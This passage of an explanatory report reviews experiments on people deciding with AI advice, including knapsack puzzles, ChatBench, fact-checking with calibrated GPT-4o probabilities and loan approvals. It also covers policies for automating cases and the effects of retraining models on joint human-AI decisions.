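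The fourth step can either use a separate group that gets no advice or have each person answer alone before seeing the recommendation. The second design shows exactly which decisions the advice changed, but people who have already committed to an answer may use advice differently. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b both with people who went straight to the chatbot and with people who answered alone first. The chatbots' own accuracy differed by 25 percentage points. Their users' accuracy differed by nine points when users went straight to the chatbot and by five when they answered first. The gap may have been smaller because people held on to their first answers, but the difference between nine and five points could also be due to chance.

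### The knapsack experiment

The knapsack study by Sühr and colleagues follows most of this procedure. An algorithm found the best packing for every puzzle, so the correct answers did not depend on the participants. Of the 1,408 people who took part, the researchers excluded 119 for reloading the page or using the browser's back button, which left 1,289. Of these, 893 had the same bonus and saw packings from one of six models or from none. The others were in a separate test of bonuses. Everyone had ten puzzles, each with 18 items and a three-minute limit.

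People without recommendations reached 90.9% of the best possible value. The last column below shows the difference between each group's score and theirs, adjusted for the time people spent on each puzzle.

| Model alone | People | Difference from no advice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 71.7% | 64 | −1.3 |
| 80.0% | 78 | +0.1 |
| 84.4% | 194 | +0.5 |
| 88.4% | 179 | +1.5 |
| 89.9% | 70 | +2.5 |
| 92.0% | 191 | +2.1 |

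Without that adjustment, joint utility rose from 89.4% with the weakest model to 92.6% with the best, only about 0.16 points for each additional point of model utility. Over the same range, δ fell from 17.5 points to 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

It is plausible but unproven that the weakest model did harm, because the result's significance depends on how one calculates the margin of error. People who saw its packings scored 1.5 points lower than people without advice. With errors clustered by person, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. In the adjusted analysis, the difference is 1.3 points and is significant at the 1% level, because the margin of error is less than half as large. Sühr and colleagues describe those errors as clustered too, but adjusting for time would not shrink the margin this much, since time explains too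 little of the variation in scores. More likely, that analysis treated the 1,810 puzzles as independent observations, although only 181 people solved them.

The results also depend on the utility function. Besides scoring packings by value, Sühr and colleagues scored each one as 1 if it was the best possible and 0 otherwise. People without advice found the best packing about 20% of the time. By this score, people significantly improved on all six models, including the best one, to which they added almost nothing when packings were scored by value. An employer who needs perfect packings and one who accepts nearly perfect ones would therefore draw different conclusions from the same decisions.

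Right-or-wrong scoring also makes it possible to estimate c. The three weakest models almost never found the best packing, so nearly all their recommendations counted as wrong, and the joint result with these models is almost the same as c. That result was close to the 20% that people achieved without advice. Nearly useless recommendations apparently neither helped people find the best packing nor hindered them much.

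### What people would have reached by keeping the better packing

Participants could see the value of both their own packing and the model's, so Sühr and colleagues also calculated what participants would have scored if they had always submitted the more valuable one.

In an invented example, a person's packings score 95% and 85% on two puzzles, and the model's score 90% and 94%. The person averages 90% and the model 92%, but keeping the better packing each time averages 94.5%. This rule can never do worse than the model, so its curve cannot fall below the 45-degree line.

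In the experiment, the rule would have raised the whole curve, most of all for the best models. People followed good models more often than bad ones, but when they departed from a good model, their own packing was more likely to be the worse of the two. The average δ of about zero with the 92% model therefore combines improvements on some puzzles with avoidable losses on others.

Hospitals could not apply this rule directly, because doctors cannot see the values of two diagnoses on a screen. In an experiment, however, the rule helps separate the causes of a poor joint result. The losses it removes cannot come from a lack of information, because the participants could see both numbers.

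### What the knapsack experiment leaves open

Sühr and colleagues are interested in models that learn from people's decisions, but they trained these six on optimal packings. This was cheaper, and it let them test all six at once instead of waiting for people to use one model before training the next. A model trained on people's packings would probably repeat more of their mistakes, which people might find harder to notice. Its joint utility could then be lower than that of a model with the same score trained on optimal packings.

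The curve consists of six points joined by straight lines. That is reasonable between 72% and 92%, where the points are fairly close together, but it gives no information about a 97% model. The range above 92% matters most to a company with a good model.

Each participant also used just one model and learned their overall score only after the last puzzle. The experiment therefore measures how people treat an unfamiliar model, whereas a radiologist may use the same software for years.

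### One dataset and two opposite conclusions

A knapsack model gives one recommendation per puzzle, so its utility is easy to measure. A chatbot's answer depends on what people ask it, and the way researchers account for this can reverse a study's result.

ChatBench contains 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers often use to compare language models. Chang and colleagues checked the official answers and removed faulty questions. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned 10 cents for each right answer.

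*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong et al.) concludes from these data that GPT-4o does better alone than with a person, but Riedl and Weidmann conclude the opposite.

| | Kong and colleagues | Riedl and Weidmann |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 88.4% | 71% |
| Llama alone | 78.7% | 39% |
| People with GPT-4o | 85.1% | better than GPT-4o alone |

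The two columns differ most for the chatbots. Llama is twice as accurate in one as in the other, although the same model answered questions from the same set.

Kong and colleagues scored each chatbot by the option it named in its conversation with the participant. Of the 2,884 cases in which people had first answered alone, they dropped 685 in which the chatbot never named an option. The chatbot's accuracy in the remaining cases fits the definition of model utility well, since it is the accuracy people would have had by following every recommendation they received. But this measure leaves out almost a quarter of the cases, and a company that let the chatbot decide would need an answer in those too. The chatbot may also have been more accurate in these conversations than it would have been alone, because of what people told it.

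Riedl and Weidmann compared people with a chatbot that had answered the questions alone in a separate test. Chang and colleagues had run this test in several ways, collecting 50 answers to each question every time. In one version, the chatbot was given five sample questions with answers and then had to reply with a single letter. In another, it could write a reply of any length, and GPT-4o then picked out the final answer. The letter-only rule leaves no room to work through a calculation, and GPT-4o scores about 48% on MMLU's high-school mathematics under it, far below its score in free text.

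The 71% most likely comes from the letter-only test. Riedl and Weidmann report a 32-point gap between the two chatbots, while the gap in free text was 25 points. They also use letter-only scores elsewhere to decide which questions a chatbot can solve. If the 71% does come from that test, they compared people who could read the chatbot's full reasoning with a chatbot that could not write out any reasoning.

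In the free-text results for mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that people with GPT-4o were significantly more accurate than people alone, but significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. This supports the less favorable conclusion about people, and the comparison does not require excluding conversations without a clear recommendation. People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone partly because they sometimes left out information the chatbot needed, such as the answer options. They could also catch some of its mistakes, but GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than Llama.

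### The two rates for GPT-4o and Llama

Kong and colleagues report how many final answers were right when the recommendation was wrong, and the reverse. Together with the accuracies, these counts give c and w for each chatbot:

| | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 1,025 of 1,160 | 818 of 1,039 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 51 of 135 (c = 0.38) | 74 of 221 (c = 0.33) |
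| Right recommendations spoiled | 89 of 1,025 (w = 0.09) | 66 of 818 (w = 0.08) |
| c / w | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Ratio needed to improve on the chatbot | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| δ (points) | −3.3 | +0.8 |

People treated the two chatbots almost identically, but improving on GPT-4o takes a much higher ratio of c to w. With Llama, the same behaviour was just good enough to break even. The gain of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

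The loss with GPT-4o is probably real, although the significance test treats every decision as independent. Clustering by person would widen the margin of error, but the variance would have to be more than two and a half times as large before the loss stopped being statistically significant.

Chang and colleagues tried to predict joint accuracy on each question from the accuracy of people alone and the chatbot alone. Their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.55 when people answered before using the chatbot and 0.63 when they went straight to it. Testing the person and the model separately is therefore a poor substitute for testing them together.

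### Gains beyond copying the chatbot

Even where a chatbot does better alone, a conversation with it might help people find answers that neither would have found separately. To test this, Riedl and Weidmann separated the questions each chatbot usually got right on its own from those it usually got wrong. On the questions the chatbot usually got wrong, its help multiplied people's odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a 40% chance to 60%. On those it usually got right, its help multiplied the odds by about 4, which would raise a 40% chance to 73%.

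The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because "could not solve" here means the chatbot failed the letter-only test. It may have solved many of these questions when it could write out the steps, and people may then have copied its answers.

Another of their analyses avoids this problem by using free-text accuracy on questions that both the person and the chatbot would probably have got wrong alone. People with a chatbot were right 4.6 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than if each question had been left to whichever of the two was more likely to be right. This is better evidence that some people gain from the conversation itself, but the effect is modest, and its estimated size depends on the statistical model used to estimate each person's chances of being right.

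Riedl and Weidmann also find that working well with a chatbot is partly a separate ability from working well alone. Across 667 people, their estimates of the two abilities had a correlation of 0.34. But most people had answered only three questions alone, and among those who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64. The two abilities still differ, but perhaps by less than the 0.34 figure suggests. A hospital that tests only its doctors' unaided accuracy could therefore misjudge who will do best with the software.

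It is less certain what this ability consists of. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate people's messages for signs that they were thinking about what the chatbot knew or needed to know. People with higher ratings did better with a chatbot, but not detectably better alone. The ratings may reflect a social skill, as the researchers suggest, or people with higher ratings may simply write clearer messages, which get better answers. The estimated effect is imprecise, and its uncertainty interval includes zero under some reasonable statistical assumptions.

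### Whether the result would hold for new questions

Clustering by person accounts for uncertainty from the choice of people but not from the choice of questions. An experiment with thousands of people and 20 questions can therefore measure δ very precisely for those questions and still provide little information about δ for other questions.

Suppose that δ varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 20 questions, the standard error of the average is at least 25 / √20, or 5.6 points, however many people take part. Reducing it to two points would take at least 156 questions.

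Riedl and Weidmann applied this reasoning to Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews and LSAT questions, where all three tasks had shown complementarity. They treated the questions as a sample from a larger set and estimated the advantage over the better of person and model for that larger set:

| Task | Questions | Advantage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 50 | +3.6 | 1.0 to 6.6 |
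| Beer reviews | 50 | +4.8 | 1.0 to 7.2 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | +4.2 | −2.1 to 9.9 |

The advantage was found for both kinds of review but not for the LSAT. There were too few LSAT questions to tell whether it exists there, and the model was wrong on only seven of them. The LSAT estimate is no smaller than the others, so the LSAT result is not evidence that the advantage disappears on new questions.

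Even these intervals may be too narrow for someone deciding whether to use the model. They assume that it would be right on 65% of new LSAT questions, as it was on the original 20. If those 20 had been a random sample, 13 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 43% and 82%. Bansal and colleagues did not choose the questions at random, so the model's accuracy on the whole test could differ from 65% for that reason too.

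A hospital with a fixed budget should therefore usually include more scans and have fewer doctors read each one. ChatBench, in which about 20 people answered each of 396 questions, comes closer to this design than the 2021 experiment.

### What older experiments can still tell us

The best-known summary of such experiments is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers work published between 2020 and mid-2023. It found no complementarity on average, meaning that people with a model did not outperform the better of the two working alone. They tended to outperform it when the person was more accurate than the model, and to fall short of it when the model was more accurate. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in 2026 and found a broadly similar pattern.

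The averages are now mainly of historical interest. The meta-analysis covers experiments from before most people had used a chatbot, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are well behind the models of late 2026, which would get far more of the ChatBench questions right. If people showed the same rates with a chatbot that was right 98% of the time as they did with GPT-4o, their joint accuracy would be about 90%, eight points lower than if they had copied every answer. They might well override such a chatbot less often, but we cannot tell how much less from experiments with weaker models.

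## Choosing when to advise, hand over or automate

For each scan, a hospital can show the doctor the model's probability, have her read the scan without advice, or use the model's answer alone. The choice can depend on how confident the model is. No experiment could test every such policy, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) show in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* how to find the best one by measuring a single curve, without any theory of how people think.

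### A curve that describes the person

For yes-or-no questions, the curve V(x) gives the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated probability x that the answer is yes. If doctors who see "30%" make the right decision on 70% of those scans, V(0.3) is 0.7. V reflects everything that affects the decision, including the doctor's own evidence, her trust in the model, her mistakes in combining her evidence with the model's probability, and how hard she tries.

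When people see the model's probability on every case, the two accuracies are

joint accuracy = average of V(x)

model accuracy = average of the larger of x and 1 − x

The averages are taken over all the probabilities the model outputs. The second formula holds because a calibrated model's prediction is correct with probability x when it is yes and 1 − x when it is no.

Joint accuracy therefore depends on the whole distribution of the model's probabilities. Two invented models illustrate this, using values of V from a fact-checking experiment. Suppose that 65% of statements are true. The first model gives every statement a 65% chance of being true. The second gives 81% to a third of the statements and 57% to the rest. Both models recommend "true" every time, so both are right 65% of the time. People are right 67% of the time with the first model, since V(0.65) is 0.67. With the second they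 are right 69% of the time, because V(0.81) is 0.79 and V(0.57) is 0.64.

### When the curve still applies after a change

The first formula is true by definition for the model that researchers used to measure V. Predicting what happens under another policy, or with another model, requires assuming that the person's chance of being right depends only on the probability she sees. When she sees 70%, she must be right equally often whether the model gave 70% to each of those cases or the designer merged equal numbers of cases at 50% and 90%.

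The assumption holds for a rational person whose evidence is independent of the model's, given the truth. It can also hold for people who make mistakes. For example, it can still hold if a doctor always gives the model's evidence half the weight it deserves, or works less hard when the model's confidence is high, as long as her weighting and effort depend only on the probability the model shows her.

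When a person and a model share evidence, the person's accuracy usually can't be written as a function V of the displayed score alone. Suppose a doctor has the same evidence as the model and sees "50%" on two groups of scans. In the first group, the model gives every scan a probability of 50%. The doctor is undecided too, and she is right half the time. In the second group, the model gives half the scans 100% and the other half 0%, but the designer shows her only the average. Because she has the same evidence, she is also certain about each scan, and she is right every time. V(0.5) would therefore have to be both 0.5 and 1.

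A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests training models to focus on information people are not already using. That would make the assumption more realistic and reduce double counting.

### Which cases to automate

If the person sees the probability x and decides, the decision is right with probability V(x). If the hospital lets "yes" stand, it is right with probability x, and if it lets "no" stand, with probability 1 − x. To get the most right decisions, the hospital should automate a case when

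V(x) < the larger of x and 1 − x

A rational person advised by a model would never be less accurate than the model, because she could always copy it. So if accuracy is the only goal, automation makes sense only where people use the advice badly.

The rule also works for other measures of utility, with V as the average utility of people's decisions. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9. For a scan with a probability x of a tumour, the average harm from automating the decision is 1 − x if the model recalls the patient and 9x if it doesn't. The hospital should compare the smaller of these with the average harm when a doctor decides.

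### How much to show the person

Whether to show the exact probability depends on the shape of V. If V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve, showing the exact probability is at least as good as showing anything vaguer.

Suppose a model gives half the statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. In the fact-checking experiment, V was 0.73 at 24% and 0.79 at 81%, so people who saw these probabilities would be right 76% of the time. If they saw only the average, 52.5%, they would be right about 63% of the time. The 13-point difference is the value of showing the two probabilities separately. This difference almost disappears where V is close to a straight line.

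V may not be convex if a confident model makes people much less careful. Hiding some of the model's confidence could then improve their decisions, as in the theory of reduced effort.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues measured V for people judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The advice came from GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They could also win a further $20, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their odds. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults made 45,030 judgements while seeing the model's probability.

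They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone, at 73.3%. But these similar averages hide large differences between cases:

| Probability shown | Model's answer right | Person right, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did much better than the model when its predictions were uncertain, and worse when they were confident. By the rule above, automation was best when the predicted probability was below 33% or above 69%. For the cases in between, the best policy was to show people the exact probability, because the measured curve was close to convex.

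In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used the curve to predict the accuracy of several policies. In September 2024 they tested five of these policies, all specified beforehand, on 2,000 other people. Each person judged eight statements under each policy. The last column below gives the average time people spent per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

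| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in second stage | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, advise on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| Automate confident cases, hand over the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| Advise on every case | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| Advise on every case, with only three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| No AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
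| Automate every case | 73.3% | not tested | 0 |

The first two policies were almost equally accurate because V is fairly flat between 33% and 69%, so the exact probability helped people little on the cases they still had to decide. People and the model both contributed, mainly by handling different cases. A fact-checking organisation would probably prefer the second policy, which saves another four seconds per statement and is only 0.2 percentage points less accurate.

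Showing people one of three probabilities worked as well as showing them the model's exact probability. The three were 24%, 57% and 81%, each the average for a range of the model's probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate an ideal rule would be if it combined the model's probability with the probability each participant gave after seeing the model's. It would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the best policy they tested.

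### How well the predictions held up

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. This is less impressive for the first two policies, because they automated more than half the statements, and the researchers calculated the accuracy on these from the model's own probabilities. Only people's decisions on the remaining statements could have proved those two predictions wrong.

The three-level policy is a better test because it showed people a different probability from the model's. A prediction based only on people's accuracy without advice would have been 61% for statements at the lowest level and 74% for those at the highest. V predicted 73% and 79%, and actual accuracy was 73% and 78%.

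V's largest error was in predicting the gain from advising people on every case, which matters most to an employer that cannot automate. V predicted that this advice would raise people's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points over no AI, but the gain was only about 3.4. People with advice did worse than predicted, and people without it did better. Together, the differences between the first-stage predictions and the results are too large for chance to explain easily.

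Part of the error may have arisen because participants in the second stage had more statements to judge and spent less time on each. Another likely cause is that the key assumption does not hold exactly. The statements GPT-4o was sure about were also slightly easier for people, so they did better without advice than V predicted. This overlap seems to have been small, because the correlation between people's unaided probabilities and the model's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. A radiologist and a model that examine the same image would probably violate the assumption more.

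### Why people did worse than a confident model

People who lose accuracy by overruling a confident model may be giving too little weight to the model's evidence or too much to their own. Agarwal and colleagues distinguished these errors by comparing people who saw the model's probabilities with people who did not. The main problem was that people overrated their own evidence. Correcting that error would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the model would have raised it by only 0.1 points. A fully rational person would have gained 2.2 points.

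Participants' stated probabilities show the same overconfidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false.

The formula that Agarwal and colleagues applied to the radiologists gives the fact-checkers weights of 0.8 for the model's evidence and 1.6 for their own evidence. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 and 0.88. A plausible explanation is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. However, the tasks and models also differed. The fact-checking estimates also assume that the recorded time and web searches capture every way the advice changed the evidence people gathered.

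Reduced effort was a smaller problem. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, though some of this difference may be because the statements the model was sure about were slightly easier. Compared with people who had no advice, those who saw a probability above 75% spent seven seconds less, and those who saw one between 25% and 75% spent one second less. On average, the quality of their own evidence barely changed. It clearly got worse only when the model gave a probability below 25%, when their chance of being right from their own evidence alone fell by 2.7 percentage points.

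A designer might try to correct people's overconfidence by exaggerating the model's probabilities, for example by showing 100% whenever the model gives 75% or more. If people kept taking the figures at face value, the best exaggeration would raise accuracy to 74.7%, close to the best policy with automation. But people who learned from experience what the figures meant would be right only 73.3% of the time, slightly less often than with the unaltered probabilities, because they could no longer tell a 75% prediction from a 99% one.

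### What changes when the model improves

If V describes people and not the model, researchers can predict joint accuracy with a new model without another experiment, by running the model on cases with known answers and averaging V over its probabilities. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues made this prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026 that newer ones have since surpassed. They used 5,000 of the statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from those above. "Best policy" means automating confident cases and advising people on the rest.

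| Model | Model alone | Advice on every case | δ (points) | Best policy | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stating a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | +2.4 | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | +0.8 | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | −2.1 | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | −3.4 | 86.7% | 13.9% |

(In the experiment, the researchers derived GPT-4o's probability from how strongly it favoured the word "true" over "false". In the other rows, the model stated a number, which was often rounded.)

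These rows are four predicted points on the collaborative characteristic function. From the first to the last, model accuracy rises by 18.9 percentage points and joint accuracy by 13.1, or about 0.7 points for each point of model accuracy. This slope is much steeper than the 0.16 in the knapsack experiment, but the human contribution still turns negative between 73% and 80% model accuracy.

With Sol and web search, the best policy still leaves 13.9% of statements to people but is less than half a percentage point better than automating everything. Most of the statements left to people have probabilities close to 33% or 69%, where people and the model do about equally well. The share of cases left to people is therefore a poor measure of how much they contribute.

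The calculation may overstate what people can add to Sol. It assumes that they would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. But in the experiment, people had internet access that GPT-4o lacked. When Sol can search the web, it can find the same pages as people, so the statements it remains uncertain about may also be hard for them.

Some of the official answers are also unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that sample is typical, Sol was wrong on only about 5% of all statements, rather than 13.6%. Some statements may therefore seem to need human judgement only because their official answers are faulty.

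### When a plain recommendation works better

In the fact-checking experiment, exact probabilities were at least as good as simpler advice in theory and about as good in practice. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found a case where a plain yes or no was better. They asked 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real loan applications from the lender Home Credit. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions:

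| Shown with the application | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Model's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the model 82%. Decisions were four percentage points more accurate with yes-or-no advice based on a 50% threshold than with the exact probability, or about three points after adjusting for differences between the applications. They were also about 7% faster. Yes-or-no advice with thresholds of 30% and 70% did not help, so simplicity alone cannot explain the gain.

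Showing a decision-maker less information can lead to a better decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose repayment and default are equally likely beforehand, and a specialist's own reading of an application gives a 40% chance of repayment. The model's estimate, based on everything she knows and more, is 55%, so approval is the better decision. But she treats the model's evidence as independent of her own and gives it half its proper weight. Her combined estimate is about 42%, and she denies the loan. If she instead sees only "above 50%", and such loans have an 80% chance of repayment on average, her combined estimate is about 57%, and she approves it.

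The same vagueness can also do harm. If she estimated 30% herself and the model estimated 95%, she would approve after seeing the exact figure but not after seeing "above 50%". The net effect depends on how often vagueness helps and how often it harms. In this experiment, the gains outweighed the losses.

The assumption behind V fails here because the specialists' evidence overlapped completely with the model's. The model had all the information in the application, and the specialists' judgements did not help predict repayment once the model's probability was known. Their best decision was always to follow the model, so the most useful advice was whatever made them follow it most often. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that the advice that would have made the fact-checkers agree with GPT-4o most often was again a yes or no, with a threshold of about 52%.

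A hospital should therefore find out whether its doctors know anything useful that the model doesn't. If they do, and V is convex, exact probabilities help them combine their knowledge with the model's. If they don't, a plain recommendation may produce better decisions, though automation would do better still. In the loan experiment, even with the best advice, the specialists were eight percentage points below the model.

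### Reasons to keep a person deciding

In many settings, decisions seem to be more accurate when people and models do separate work. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, and Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. But some reasons to involve a person are unrelated to accuracy.

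The law can also affect whether an employer automates a decision. In the EU, duties for many high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among these duties. Oversight does not always require a person to make every decision, so an employer should check what the law requires before ruling out automation.

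Liability is another reason to keep a human decision-maker. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that doctors remain liable for decisions they make with software, and that American mortgage lenders remain responsible for loans that break the rules even when an automated system recommended approval. A lender must also be able to defend a refusal if a customer claims discrimination, which is difficult if the only reason is a score that nobody can explain. Wells Fargo, facing such a lawsuit, describes its scoring algorithm as a tool that sends riskier applications to more experienced staff. Under that arrangement, a person still makes the lending decision.

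People may also want a human to decide about their liberty, health or livelihood, and to answer for the result. This gives an employer a reason to accept some loss of accuracy, but the decision-maker must have the time and authority to disagree with the model. Someone who has to approve hundreds of recommendations an hour can do little more than sign off on them.

Having doctors decide some of the automated cases can also reveal when a model has become unreliable. The rule for automation relies on calibrated probabilities, and a model can lose its calibration when the patients or scanners change. The hospital may not notice if nobody looks at the scans on which the model is confident. It could send a random sample of these scans to doctors who don't see the model's answer, and investigate the disagreements. This takes some time and may reduce accuracy on the sampled cases, but both losses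 are far smaller than if doctors decided every case.

An employer can use V to estimate how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person to decide every case, but not to measure how much these reasons for doing so are worth. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, this requirement lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with the best policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, the predicted loss is 3.7 points. If people keep responding to advice in the same way, the loss will usually grow as models become more confident and more accurate, and employers will need stronger reasons to accept it.

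## What happens when the model is retrained on joint decisions

Because finding the correct answer is expensive, companies often train models on people's recorded decisions. Once doctors use a model, their diagnoses are joint decisions, so the next model learns from the last model's mistakes that doctors accepted.

Sühr and colleagues describe this process as a series of deployments. In each one, people make decisions using the current model, and the firm then trains a new model to match those decisions. The theory assumes that the firm trains only on the latest decisions and that the new model imitates them perfectly, so the new model's utility equals the joint utility from the previous deployment.

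The *learning path* is the series of joint utilities that follows from a first model of a given utility. A *stable point* is a joint utility that stays the same in every later deployment. On the graph of joint utility against model utility, the path looks like a staircase. Each vertical step from the 45-degree line to the curve gives the joint utility with the current model, and each horizontal step back to the line gives the utility of the next model. Stable points lie on the line, where the human contribution δ is zero.

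### A path that rises and a path that falls

Suppose people always correct half of a model's errors (c = 0.5) and change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (w = 0.05). If a is the model's accuracy, joint accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45a. The next model, retrained on these joint decisions, has the same accuracy.

| Model accuracy | Weak first model | Strong first model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.0% | 95.0% |
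| After one retraining | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| After two | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| After three | 88.1% | 91.3% |
| After four | 89.6% | 91.1% |

Both paths approach c / (c + w), or 90.9%. Retraining greatly improves the weak model but makes the strong one worse. If a hospital kept the 95% model unchanged, its joint accuracy would stay at 92.8%, and automating the decisions would raise it to 95%.

The stable point depends only on the ratio of c to w, but the speed of approach depends on their size. Each retraining leaves 1 − c − w of the remaining distance, here 45%. If both rates were a tenth as large, four retrainings would bring the weak model only to 66.3%. With the rates people showed when using GPT-4o in ChatBench, the stable point would be about 81%, well below the chatbot's own 88%.

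### The two propositions

Sühr and colleagues prove that if people never lower the utility of any model's recommendations, the learning path never falls and eventually reaches a stable point. They also prove that the path never rises, and still reaches a stable point, if people never raise that utility.

In the proof for steady improvement, each new model starts at the last joint utility and people do not lower it, so the next joint utility is at least as high. Utility has a maximum and, by its definition, a smallest possible change, so joint utility can rise only a limited number of times and is stable after the last rise. The proof for steady harm is the same in reverse.

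Utility can stay the same after one deployment and still change after a later one. People may have corrected some of the model's wrong answers and changed equally many right ones to wrong ones. The next model, trained on those decisions, would then have the same utility but make different mistakes, which people might find easier to correct.

The smallest possible change applies to single answers, while an average over many people and cases can change by less. In the illustration, the path approaches 90.9% without reaching it, though the difference would soon be too small for a hospital to notice.

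The propositions' conditions are very strict because they must hold for every case. When answers are either right or wrong, steady improvement requires that people never change a right answer to a wrong one, and steady harm requires that they never correct a wrong one. The proofs still work if the conditions hold only on average for each model, but even then, steady improvement is impossible if people sometimes overrule a perfect model. Most real curves therefore probably lie above the 45-degree line for weak models and below it for strong ones, as in the illustration.

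### When the first model determines the result

In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon used a drawing to show that a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal at least once if it stays inside the square, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. The curve can also cross the diagonal several times.

Suppose that a curve meets the line at 60%, 75% and 90%. People make models between 60% and 75% worse and models between 75% and 90% better. Near 75%, each retraining doubles the distance from 75%, and farther away it halves the distance to 60% or 90%. Two almost equal models could then develop as follows:

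| First model | After one retraining | After two | After three | After four | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 73% | 71% | 67% | 63.5% | 60% |
| 76% | 77% | 79% | 83% | 86.5% | 90% |

Two models that start two percentage points apart end up 30 points apart. A model at exactly 75% would stay there, but the slightest change would send it up or down. In this situation, a firm would gain far more from improving its first model slightly than from retraining it many times. But nobody has measured a curve of this shape.

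Retraining may never reach a stable point, even when one exists. Suppose that doctors check a 60% accurate model so carefully that they are right 90% of the time, and a 90% accurate model so carelessly that they are right only 60% of the time. Retraining would then alternate between the two levels forever, even if a 75% accurate model would have been stable.

### Why imitation may not preserve people's improvements

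The first illustration assumes that people correct half of every new model's errors. But a retrained model's errors are mostly ones that people failed to correct before. Suppose that doctors answering yes-or-no questions always react in the same way to the same kind of scan and recommendation, and keep any answer that the model agrees with. On 100 scans, they correct 20 of the 60% model's 40 errors and spoil 3 of its right answers. The next model is right on 77 scans, but because it repeats the doctors' own answers, they don't change any, and accuracy stays at 77% instead of rising towards 90.9%.

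A model also can't imitate doctors perfectly when they disagree about identical scans. A model that learns the most common answer can be more accurate than the average doctor, because it avoids mistakes that only a few doctors make. But it keeps the mistakes they share and may make them more often than the doctors do.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people called 53% of all the groups sad, and they were right 63% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers was right slightly more often, 66% of the time, but it had a larger bias and called 65% of the groups sad. When people's answers are inconsistent, a network can match more of them by choosing the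 slightly more common answer in doubtful cases.

New participants then worked with this network. Before seeing its answers, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. While working with it, they called 56.3% sad in their first answers, rising to 61.4% by the end. People's own judgement can therefore change between retrainings, and c and w can change with it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a lasting change of this kind, in which participants kept making a biased system's mistakes after they stopped receiving its advice.

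If each new model is less accurate than the decisions it learned from, the loss accumulates with repeated retraining. In the first illustration, losing five percentage points at each retraining would lower the model's stable accuracy from 90.9% to 81.8%, and joint accuracy to 86.8%. Sühr and colleagues represent imperfect imitation by tilting the 45-degree line, and acknowledge that such imitation can turn improvement into harm.

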